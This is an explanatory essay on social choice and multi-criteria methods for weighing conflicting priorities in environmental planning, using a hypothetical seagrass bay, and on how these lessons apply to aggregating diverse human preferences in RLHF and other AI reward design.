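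Engineers often choose between designs by scoring them on several criteria, and they disagree about whether Arrow's theorem applies to this. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) traces the dispute. George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem undermines popular methods based on customers' preferences. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied that engineers mostly combine criteria, not people's preferences, and that Arrow's conditions are unreasonable for criteria. Maarten Franssen answered in 2005 that the two problems have the same structure and that the conditions are reasonable if properly interpreted.

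The condition that the method must work for any preferences is the easiest to question. People can change their minds, but a survey of the bay's seagrass gives only one ranking of the plans. The philosopher Susan Hurley made this argument about moral values. The argument doesn't settle the matter, because related theorems apply even to a single fixed set of rankings.

Jacobs and colleagues adapt Arrow's conditions to design criteria and show how a scoring method can go wrong. Their team of engineers scores three designs on yield, safety, controllability and revenue, with equal weights:

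| Scale | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent) | 4 + 5 + 4 + 1 = **14** | 5 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 13 | 2 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 11 |
| 1 (worst of the three) to 3 (best) | 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 = **9** | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 |

They attribute the change of winner to unseen extra designs that occupy places on the five-point scale. If the five-point scores really mean "inadequate" to "excellent", a simpler explanation is that A is excellent on safety and B is inadequate, and the three-point ranking discards most of that difference.

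Better measurement alone doesn't solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues collect proofs that the impossibility remains even when each criterion has a proper numerical scale, as long as nobody can compare one criterion with another. Combining income measured in pounds with habitat measured in hectares therefore still requires a price per hectare. Rescaling both from 0 to 1 implies such a price but hides it.

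If the criteria are comparable, acceptable methods exist. Jacobs and colleagues think engineering criteria will rarely be comparable. No gain in production speed can make up for a product that is too weak to work, and some people refuse on principle to trade safety or nature for money. An official can often deal with both problems by treating such requirements as constraints and comparing only the plans that meet them. For those plans, a price such as £8,500 a hectare provides the comparison that the theorem requires. People can challenge the price, but the theorem doesn't prevent an official from choosing one.

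Scores that have a true zero and are never negative are also an exception, because they can be combined by multiplying them. In the bay, multiplying income (in thousands of pounds) by hectares selects closing North and South, which scores 400 × 80 = 32,000. Closing South alone comes second, with 30,000. The analyst doesn't need a price per hectare, and the ranking is the same in pounds or euros.

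Multiplying still involves a value judgment, because it treats a 1 per cent gain in income as making up for roughly a 1 per cent loss of habitat. If an official thinks income matters more and multiplies by income twice, closing North alone wins. The result also depends on where the analyst sets zero for habitat. Suppose 40 hectares of seagrass just outside the bay are already safe, and the analyst includes them in every plan's total. Closing North alone then wins with 800 × 70 = 56,000, compared with 400 × 120 = 48,000 for closing North and South.

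### Dividing the resource instead

An authority that is spending a fund or making many separate decisions can use a proportional rule instead of choosing one plan. The rule gives each group influence over a share of the result in proportion to the group's size. The virtual accounts in Winterthur worked roughly like this.

Suppose a town has £10 million to spend on nature. Sixty residents want it spent on woodland and 40 want it spent on wetland. Each resident's score is the amount, in millions of pounds, that goes to their preferred habitat.

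| Rule | Woodland | Wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | £10 million | £0 |
| Max-min | £5 million | £5 million |
| Highest product of all 100 scores | £6 million | £4 million |

Maximising the sum gives everything to the majority, because each extra pound for woodland pleases 60 people and each extra pound for wetland pleases only 40. Max-min gives the two sides equal amounts, and would do so even if only one resident wanted wetland. Maximising the product gives the proportional split. If woodland gets *x* million, the product is *x*<sup>60</sup> × (10 − *x*)<sup>40</sup>, which is highest when *x* is 6.

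Proportional rules suit grants, small restoration projects and shares of a catch quota, where part of the resource is still useful and one group's share does little harm to another. They are less suitable when a project, such as a dam, is worth having only if it is complete. If the woodland supporters wanted a single reserve that cost £7 million, their £6 million would not buy it.

Groups can sometimes take turns instead. If the bay's authority used P, Q and R for one year each, the fishers would average 7 points a year, the hoteliers 8.3 and the divers 3.3. Each group would get its favourite plan equally often, but the divers would do worse than if the authority used Q or R every year. Taking turns also works only when a plan's effects can be reversed, and one year of trawling could destroy seagrass that takes decades to grow back.

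Compensation can partly divide the benefits of a single plan among the groups. Suppose the scores for P, Q and R are incomes in millions of pounds. The authority could choose P and have the divers receive £3 million from the fishers and £2 million from the hoteliers. The incomes would then be 7, 7 and 6, which is better for every group than Q's 6, 6 and 5. Different payments would make P better than R for every group. This is a strong argument for choosing the plan with the highest total, but only if the payments are made and money can replace what a group loses. Without the payments, P leaves the divers with £1 million.

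## Who ought to decide the trade-offs?

After choosing a rule for combining priorities, someone still has to decide whose priorities should go into it. In practice, agencies, contractors and software defaults all influence the trade-offs, often without anyone having planned it. Some people think elected bodies should decide, while others would leave the decision to the people a plan affects or to a panel of citizens, or would base it on what people would pay. Still others argue that nobody should set a single weight.

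### Elected bodies

The usual democratic view is that legislators and ministers set the aims and analysts work out how to meet those aims. Voters can remove a minister who gives up too much seagrass, but not the analyst who wrote the formula. Munda (2003), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)*, says that policymakers keep this responsibility even when they consult widely, and warns them against using public participation or scientific studies to avoid it.

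Laws seldom set weights for competing goals. US fisheries law requires regional councils to seek the catch that gives "the greatest overall benefit to the Nation", taking account of food, recreation and marine ecosystems, but it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. Legislators often agree on such wording because they could not agree on a number, which leaves the choice to an agency. Congress, for example, capped the acreage of the farmland programme but left officials to set the points.

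An analyst can return the choice to politicians by working out what each interpretation of the law would cost. Suppose the law requires the bay's authority to "conserve seagrass while sustaining the fishery". A minister could compare the costs of protecting 30, 50 and 80 hectares and sign off on one, and the legislature could overrule that decision. This works only if politicians are willing to be seen choosing; otherwise, the current arrangement continues.

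Political priorities also change during the life of many plans. Munda recalls that about 40 years earlier, security on the border with France was an important policy criterion in Spain, and the environment counted for almost nothing. A 30-year planning tool therefore needs set dates for elected members to reconsider its aims.

### What people would pay

Cost-benefit analysis takes its weights from what people would pay for a gain or accept for a loss. A plan passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Munda (2017), in *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, sets out the case for this approach before criticising it. The case is that elections are mostly votes for representatives rather than particular policies, that nobody can hold a referendum on every decision, and that payments reflect how strongly people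 feel, which votes do not.

But payments depend on income as well as strength of feeling. Suppose closing Middle would cost fishing crews £400,000 a year, and visitors would pay £500,000 a year for the protected seagrass. The closure passes by £100,000. If the crews earn £20,000 each and the visitors £60,000, however, a pound probably matters more to the crews. Distributional weights adjust for this:

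weight on a household's pound = (reference income ÷ household's income)<sup>*η*</sup>

The number *η* (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. With a reference income of £60,000 and an *η* of 1, each pound the crews lose counts three times, so their loss counts as £1.2 million and the closure fails. In this case, any *η* above about 0.2 reverses the result.

Someone has to choose *η*, and Munda points out that it is unclear whether economists, policymakers or society should do so. Leaving the weights out is also a choice, because it treats the existing distribution of income as the best one. Distributional weights answer the objection about income well, but using them returns part of the decision to a public authority.

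They also don't settle who should pay whom. *Conceptions of Value in Environmental Decision-Making* (O'Neill and Spash, 2000), a workshop summary, describes a survey of bird hunters. On average, the hunters would pay $247 to preserve a marsh but would demand $1,044 to agree to its destruction. The first figure applies if the hunters have no right to the marsh, and the second if they do.

Residents might similarly pay £6,000 a year to keep a hectare of seagrass but demand about four times as much, £25,000, to give it up. The tool would close none of the bay using the first figure and all of it using the second. The survey can't show which figure to use, because that depends on who is entitled to the seagrass.

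Christmas (2017), in *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment*, argues that the difficulty of pricing environmental goods undermines the prices that analysts construct, but not the prices that form in a real market with properly assigned property rights. A diving club that owned the seagrass could refuse to sell it. But someone would first have to decide that the club should own it, and people not yet born could not bid for it.

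Offering money can change what people think of a plan. O'Neill and Spash report a Swiss survey in which 50.8 per cent of respondents said they would accept a waste repository in their community. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent when the proposal included government compensation for residents. Some respondents may have seen the money as a bribe.

### The people affected

Another view is that the people who have to live with a plan, especially those with rights in the area, should decide. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek Indigenous peoples' free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. A benefit elsewhere, however large, doesn't outweigh a right of this kind.

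It is often unclear who counts as affected. Munda's 2003 paper describes a proposal to expand a ski resort in the Catalan Pyrenees. People living nearby expected tourists and income, while conservationists in Barcelona objected because the site was close to a natural park. The valley alone would probably favour the expansion, but Catalonia as a whole might not. In a study of water management in the Sicilian town of Troina, Munda's team at first included only groups within the town. The team did not realise that outsiders also had a stake until it worked out the options.

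The boundary is even harder to draw for a forest that stores carbon, because everyone on Earth benefits, including people not yet born. The dispute over the global restoration map was partly about this. If everyone affected has an equal say, the few people who live in the forest can always be outvoted, but giving only residents a say leaves everyone else unrepresented.

Separating rights from interests answers part of this objection. Rights holders could have a veto over what happens in their own place, while others with an interest could argue, offer payment or vote on the remaining plans. Suppose a community with ancestral fishing rights in South vetoes its closure. To meet a target of 50 hectares, the authority must then close North and Middle, which costs £200,000 a year more than closing South alone. The people whose boats use North and Middle bear this cost, so they would want to know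 how the authority established that the community holds this right.

A veto can't protect people who are unable to use it. Munda gives the example of an Amazonian community that has had little contact with outsiders. Inviting its members to a focus group may matter less than making sure a project does not threaten their survival. Future generations also need someone to act for them, or a limit that present majorities can't easily remove.

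### A panel of citizens

A panel of ordinary citizens could hear evidence, question experts and discuss the plans before choosing. People sometimes change their minds when they hear others' reasons, and a panel can ask what would be right for the community instead of what each member would pay. O'Neill and Spash compare citizens' juries with payment surveys. Jurors can help reframe the question, but their conclusions are often unclear and sometimes inconsistent, whereas a survey produces a figure that a finance department can use.

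O'Neill and Spash observe that "willingness to say" on a panel can be as unevenly distributed as willingness to pay, since confident speakers have more influence. Random selection can also leave out a small group with a lot to lose. If 2 per cent of residents fish for a living, a random panel of 24 has a 62 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for fishers, but then have to decide which other groups deserve reserved seats.

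Nobody elected the panel, so people who lose out may ask why they should accept its decision. An authority can give the panel a mandate by agreeing beforehand how it will use the panel's decision. For an environmental plan in England's New Forest, the Environment Agency agreed to abide by the decisions of a group whose members represented selected interests and were not a random sample of citizens. The group's criteria changed the priorities in the draft, and the agency then put the revised plan out to wider consultation.

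Scale is also a problem for panels. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis and Cost-Benefit Analysis* favours participatory weighting over cost-benefit analysis in several respects, including open debate, but concludes that participatory weighting can't provide representative information about a wider population's values. A survey of several thousand people could test whether the panel's priorities are unusual, though most respondents would not have heard the evidence the panel heard. A panel also couldn't meet to set every catch limit, but it could choose the harvest control rule used to set them.

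### No single weight

The view that nobody should set a single weight starts from the claim that values are only weakly comparable. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, distinguish this from strong comparability, under which a single term such as "worth more money" can rank all options. Under weak comparability, no single term can do this, but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgment.

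One of their arguments comes from the philosopher Peter Geach's analysis of the word "good". A good economist is a person, but not necessarily a good person. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, concludes that when we hear that one thing is better than another, we should ask "better what?" Closing North and South could make the bay a better nature reserve and a worse fishery, without making it better or worse overall.

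In 1919, the philosopher Otto Neurath compared two factories that make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. At market prices, the first is cheaper if 60 tons of coal cost less than 100 workers. A planner who cares about the future must also ask whether water or solar power will replace coal, and whether people might freeze if it runs out. Neurath saw no way to reduce such questions to a common unit. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek replied that an economy can't use its resources rationally without a common unit.

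Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, sets out a standard argument that some options really can't be ranked. Suppose an official can't say whether saving a seagrass meadow is better or worse than saving a village's fishing fleet. If the two were equal, adding £10 to the fleet's income would make saving the fleet better. Most people would still be unable to choose, which suggests that the options aren't equal. Some philosophers think that cases like this reflect vagueness or uncertainty instead. Herlitz argues that a single number misrepresents them on any of these explanations, because numbers always put one option ahead or make them equal.

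Every decision implies a trade-off. Closing only North and South, for example, implies a price of £8,000 to £20,000 a hectare, even if the authority's members refuse to name one. But that doesn't show that they have or need a general rate. They could reasonably give up more income per hectare as seagrass became scarcer, or if a meadow had a special history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all situations.

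Martinez-Alier and colleagues agree that anyone who calculates an overall utility has to make trade-offs, but deny that every multi-criteria method works this way. Outranking methods compare plans in pairs and rank higher the one that does better on the more important criteria. Suppose the criteria are income, seagrass and winter access for the smallest boats, all equally important. Closing only North does better on income and access than closing both North and South, so it wins by two criteria to one, and nobody has to enter a price per hectare of seagrass.

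That simple version ignores the size of each difference, so the result would be the same if closing both grounds saved 500 more hectares instead of 50. A veto threshold can correct this. If a plan can't beat one that protects at least 40 hectares more, neither of these two plans wins, and officials have to decide between them. Outranking avoids a constant rate of exchange, but someone must still make value judgments when setting the threshold and choosing the criteria. Adding fishing jobs as a separate criterion, for example, would add a vote for the plan that favours the boats.

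In a 2003 paper, Munda accepts that weighting criteria amounts to weighting groups in society. In Munda's method, social multi-criteria evaluation, researchers use interviews, documents and surveys to learn what people want. They take the weights from a few clear ethical positions, rather than averaging participants' weights, and show how the ranking changes under each position. This prevents a dominant speaker from setting the weights, but gives the researchers more power. In the Pyrenees study, the researchers turned what people said into formal criteria and held long discussions to limit the bias of colleagues with strong ecological convictions. Munda's safeguard is to publish the assumptions so that others can challenge them.

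Refusing a common scale can also be wasteful, which is a modern version of Hayek's complaint. Suppose an authority can't rank hiring a wildlife warden against repairing a harbour. In January it chooses between them and hires the warden for £50,000. In June it faces the same choice, with a warden now costing £40,000 and the price of the repair unchanged, and it repairs the harbour. Each choice is defensible, but repairing the harbour in January and hiring the warden in June would have bought the same things for £10,000 less. Herlitz calls this loss value leakage and compares it to a coordination problem.

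An authority that knows both choices are coming can avoid the loss by comparing the two pairs of purchases. Separate agencies may not be able to make that comparison, so a provisional common price would help them. Herlitz objects that any such price is partly arbitrary, since several prices would fit the comparisons people are sure about. A provisional price is easier to defend for routine purchases than for an irreversible loss, such as the bay's last seagrass.

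### Can modellers keep their own values out?

All these answers assume that analysts can supply facts and leave the values to someone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, challenged that assumption. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

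Suppose biologists see a 20 per cent chance that trawling will permanently destroy the seagrass in Middle, and the tool accepts only "destroyed" or "not destroyed". If a needless closure is as bad as losing the seagrass, the modeller should enter "destroyed" only when the chance is above 50 per cent. If losing the seagrass is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Two honest modellers could therefore make different entries from the same evidence.

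A planning tool is applied science, so Rudner's argument applies to it even if, as Wavell objected, the argument covers only applied science. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also defends a role for values. In Douglas's view, scientists may consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to demand, but may not treat their preference for a result as evidence for it.

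The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science by arguing that scientists can report their uncertainty instead of settling it. In this case the modeller could enter 20 per cent and let the authority decide how much risk to accept. Giving a figure is usually better than a yes or no, and tools should allow it. But the 20 per cent depends on which surveys the biologists trusted and how they modelled recovery, and a large model contains hundreds of such choices. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws, but maintains that science advisers can't avoid value judgments in practice.

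If modellers can't avoid these judgments, they need to know whose values to use. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that they should often use the values of the public or its representatives instead of their own. For the seagrass entry, the modeller could ask the authority's members how they weigh a needless closure against a permanent loss. Modellers can't ask about every choice, so they would have to identify the few that could change the plan. Where the public is divided, the modeller still needs one of the earlier answers about who should decide.

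### Five versions of the bay's tool

Each answer would require the bay's authority to build its tool differently, even with the same survey data and the same eight plans.

| Who decides | What goes into the tool | What the tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Elected members | A target or weight they have approved | The best plan under each plausible reading of the law, with its cost |
| People, through what they would pay | Payment surveys, incomes and a value for *η* | Net benefit with and without income weights, and who gains and loses |
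| Those affected | A map of rights and a record of consent | Plans that have consent, and what each refusal costs other people |
| A citizens' panel | A few contrasting plans, and any criteria the panel adds | The panel's choice, its reasons and any dissent |
| Nobody sets a single weight | Results in their own units, veto thresholds and several ethical positions | A separate ranking for each position, with no overall score |

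An authority could combine some of these designs, but the order matters. Suppose elected members set a target of 50 hectares and the rights holders refuse to close South. The only plan left would be to close North and Middle, so a citizens' panel would have nothing to decide. With a target of 30 hectares, the panel could choose between closing both and closing North alone, and would have to decide whether 20 more hectares are worth £400,000 a year.

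## What does this teach about aligning AI with many people's preferences?

Companies that train chatbots have a problem much like the bay authority's. Their users disagree about what makes a good answer, but training needs one number to maximise. A common solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns to score the chatbot's answers from people's judgments of them.

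### One score from many people's choices

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to a question, and annotators pick the better of two.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

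The second step typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>score of B − score of A</sup>)

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one correct set of scores. If 73 per cent of annotators choose A, the fitted scores are the same whether everyone mildly prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or the other 27 per cent firmly prefer B.

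Developers who fit one score to the preferences of people who really disagree have chosen a rule for combining those preferences, even if they never discussed one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends this point to every method of training on preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the rule as the Borda count, the voting method that gives points for first, second and third place. In effect, it ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. The model's scores follow this order because, at the best fit, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer.

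Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 people and three options, which could be three answers to one question:

| People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

People prefer C to a randomly chosen rival 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for B and 43 per cent for A, so standard training would rank C first. Yet C has the fewest first choices, and 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, selects A. A third method, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest majority in the circle and selects B.

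Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they fit the scores. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the rule then amounts to counting how many majority contests each answer wins. In this example, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university applications. Most of the pupils are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose a paragraph on the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for 80 per cent of pupils and 20 points better for the other 20 per cent. Including it raises the average score by 3.2 points, but the answer without it is preferred in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to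 leave it out.

If the low-income pupils gained only 2 points each, the paragraph would lower the average by 0.4 and the chatbot would be right to omit it. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Planners who use swing weighting at least ask people how much each difference matters to them.

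Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. If half of all annotators choose A and half choose B, they may all be indifferent or split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which two comparisons per person were enough, under certain assumptions, to tell such populations apart. Developers can use this information only if they record which answers came from the same person.

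Near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. Suppose answers are ranked by their average win rate, and 55 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. A developer adds B2, which is B with one clumsy phrase, and everyone prefers B to B2. A beats each rival 55 per cent of the time, so its average is 55 per cent. B beats A 45 per cent of the time and B2 every time, so its average is 72.5 per cent and it moves into first place. Adding a useless plan had the same effect on the min-max scores earlier. Language models produce near-copies all the time, so the fault is more likely to matter here than in a list of eight closures. One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to decide when two answers count as close.

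Reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared, based on the features they share with answers that people have compared. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can score answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A, because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once and can get this one wrong in order to match others that have more influence on the fit. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

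Nash learning from human feedback trains a model without reducing preferences to a single score. The model's answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. When majority preferences form a cycle, the model gives a mixture of answers. For the 23 people above, it would give answer B 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C 9 per cent, so the answer that standard training ranks first would appear least often. In the worst case, Nash learning also loses less of the achievable average benefit than standard training, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a much smaller loss.

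### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One proposal is to have a jury rank the answers to each question, combine the rankings with a stated rule, and train the model on the result. Arrow's theorem would still apply, but outsiders could see which rule the developers chose and object to it.

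Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made a more specific proposal in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what would suit a particular group, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more unusual. Their method sorts annotators by their choices into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward model to each. It then repeatedly trains the language model on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

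They tested a single reward model on two groups with opposing tastes, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority in the training data | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Even with a two-to-one majority, the model was no better for the minority than guessing, which would be right half the time. After training with a ten-to-one majority, the standard language model beat the original model 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The max-min model's figures were 57.5 and 60 per cent, respectively.

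These results are weaker evidence about real people because the researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to simulate the annotators and judge the answers. They also built the groups to disagree and told the program that there were two, whereas real annotators may not fall into clear groups. *MPO* (2025) also notes practical limitations in both max-min training and training on a weighted sum of rewards. Halpern has worked on an alternative that doesn't sort people into groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split, so if 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, models with 70 per cent of the total weight rank A above B.

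Using max-min also requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons can't show this. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 3 points to all of one group's scores fits that group's choices equally well. As with the divers' scores earlier, adding the points can change what max-min selects. Developers who use the rule therefore have to decide what counts as equally well off.

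### Training CAPTAIN on local feedback

Conservation planners may soon borrow these methods. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose using RLHF in CAPTAIN, the program that learned to choose protected areas in a simulated world. CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would respond to it, and the program would train again on a combined reward. In simplified form:

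reward = score for biological targets and costs + α × score from local feedback

The scaling factor α has the same role as *w* in the bay. The higher α is, the more biological benefit the program will give up to satisfy local people.

People could give feedback by choosing between plans, marking places on a map or commenting in words. The program would turn a mark on a sacred site, for example, into a penalty or reward spread over the surrounding land. A large enough biological gain could then outweigh that penalty or reward, so a community that considers the site untouchable would need a constraint instead.

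*Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs*, an earlier version by Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, had no separate scores for different groups. In the 2026 proposal, Silvestro and colleagues first consider a weighted average of group scores, with higher weights for vulnerable or displaced groups so that the most vocal people don't dominate. But an average can produce a plan that satisfies nobody, so they prefer the max-min rule from MaxMin-RLHF. They also want the program to return several acceptable plans for people to discuss.

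Someone would still have to set α and define the groups. Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying α to see how biological gains trade off against local satisfaction, but don't say who would choose the final value. The groups would come from "prior stakeholder mapping". Charities, universities and civil society groups would host the workshops and run the analysis, so they could easily end up making these decisions.

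Under a max-min rule, the list of groups can matter even more than the weights would. The objections of ten charcoal burners could determine the plan for a whole district if the organisers list the burners as a separate group, but may have no effect if the organisers count them among 2,000 farmers.

Before any workshop, Silvestro and colleagues would have language models play local officials and residents, but only to test the software. The tests would examine, for example, which kind of feedback works best, how much is needed to change a plan, and what happens when feedback is contradictory. They rule out replacing real people with simulated ones, since real people have authority and experience that a model lacks. The texts used to train commercial models also contain little Indigenous knowledge. The proposal has no field results yet, so nobody knows whether communities would find the revised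 plans fairer.

### Language models that write the reward

Language models can also write a planning tool's reward. The main test case is ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some stop listening, and a call from a health worker can get them to start again. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), about 200,000 women are enrolled at any time, and staff can make 1,000 calls a week.

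ARMMAN chooses whom to call using a restless bandit, a model in which each woman is either engaged or not, and her chance of changing depends on whether she gets a call. The program calls the women for whom a call would add most to the expected reward. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), which covers five years of the work, reports that the method kept more women engaged and improved their health behaviour.

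The reward determines whose engagement counts most, and health workers may want to change it without writing code. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) used a language model to write the reward code from a plain-language request. But a request can leave a trade-off unresolved. If a worker asks for priority for low-income women and older women, one version of the code might reward engagement only among women who are both. Another might reward it among women who are either, with double weight for those who are both. Both are fair readings, but they would send the calls to different people.

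In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that this earlier system sometimes helped one group at the other's expense, or chose a reward when another was better for both. In their version, called a social choice language model, the language model writes 20 candidate rewards but doesn't choose among them. A simulation scores how well each candidate meets each part of the request, and a formula the user has picked (the highest sum, product or minimum of those scores) selects one.

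They tested it in simulations based on ARMMAN's data, with 2,100 women and 210 calls at each step. The formula here was the sum:

| Who selects the reward | Gain for the groups in the request | Unrequested shift between other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, also asked to avoid such shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Formula | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Formula, with avoiding such shifts as an objective | 15.4% | 0.10 |

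Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit. Adding the same aim to the formula as an objective cut side effects by about two-thirds. This is a good argument for keeping the choice in a formula that people can inspect.

However, the system is less "social" than the word implies. It treats the phrases in one worker's request as voters, and the women who might receive a call have no vote. Verma and colleagues say it could easily accept requests from several users. They also had to invent the effect of a call on each woman, because the real data contained too few calls.

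Later studies have focused more on the technique than on who gets a say. *VORTEX* (2025) used a language model to adjust the reward for 800 simulated women. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trained a language model specifically to write such rewards, and warns that small health datasets make it easier for the model to learn the wrong patterns.

### Letting people vote on the result

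In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used people's votes as the reward for a program that designed rules for sharing money in a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the rule shared it out.

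Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poorer players put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would share it like this:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

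The researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote like earlier human players, then trained the program to win these networks' votes. New players tried the program's rule and one of the standard rules, then voted for the one they wanted to use again. The program's rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the second rule and 54.5 per cent against the third. It had no reliable lead over the third rule when players' starting coins were most unequal. It was similar to the third rule, but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

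A second program was trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. Its rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. In a vote among 736 people, 57 per cent preferred the rule from the program trained on imitations of human players.

The researchers describe their method as a way to avoid building in their own values, but rewarding a program for winning a majority is also a value judgment. That reward didn't lead to a rule that exploited the minority here, partly because the rich player could refuse to pay in. A village that loses its fishing ground may have nothing to withhold. In a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) also caution that results from such simulations are only as reliable as the model of people's behaviour. This is a serious limitation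 for public policy, because nobody can test a catch limit with thousands of volunteers in ten short rounds.

AI can also draft a statement of a group's shared position. Halpern and colleagues cite the Habermas machine, an AI mediator by Tessler and colleagues, as an example of a system that helps groups deliberate and find common ground. Such statements could help a planning group agree on its objectives. They are less likely to settle a trade-off, because fishers and divers could both endorse "protect the seagrass and keep the fleet viable" and still disagree about every plan for the bay.

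### Which planning lessons carry over

Planners can publish the value they assign to a hectare of seagrass. A reward model's code contains no such number, but its developers can publish the choices that determine its trade-offs, such as the mix of training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the one trained only on harmlessness data and 25 per cent for the one trained on both. The proportions of the two kinds of data therefore work rather like weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

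Developers also choose how strongly to train a model towards higher reward scores. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher. Light training might lead the model to give that answer 55 per cent of the time, while training 20 times as strong would raise this to 98 per cent. This technical setting therefore determines how often the model still gives an answer that a minority prefers.

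Recording disagreement transfers well to AI alignment. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, much as multicriteria mapping does for plans. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of the range, one of these models rated the harmful answer higher only 13 per cent of the time, but it was 2 percentage points less accurate on ordinary questions than the standard model. This caution suits dangerous requests, but on political or cultural questions it could penalise any answer that some people dislike.

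Experience from planning also suggests that people should see the result of their choices and be able to revise them. Longyearbyen's residents designed energy systems that cost far more than they later said they would accept. RLHF annotators mostly judge one pair of answers at a time, which tells them little about how the finished chatbot will behave. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good properties doesn't guarantee a language model with the same ones. Developers could show people a range of the trained model's answers and collect objections before release.

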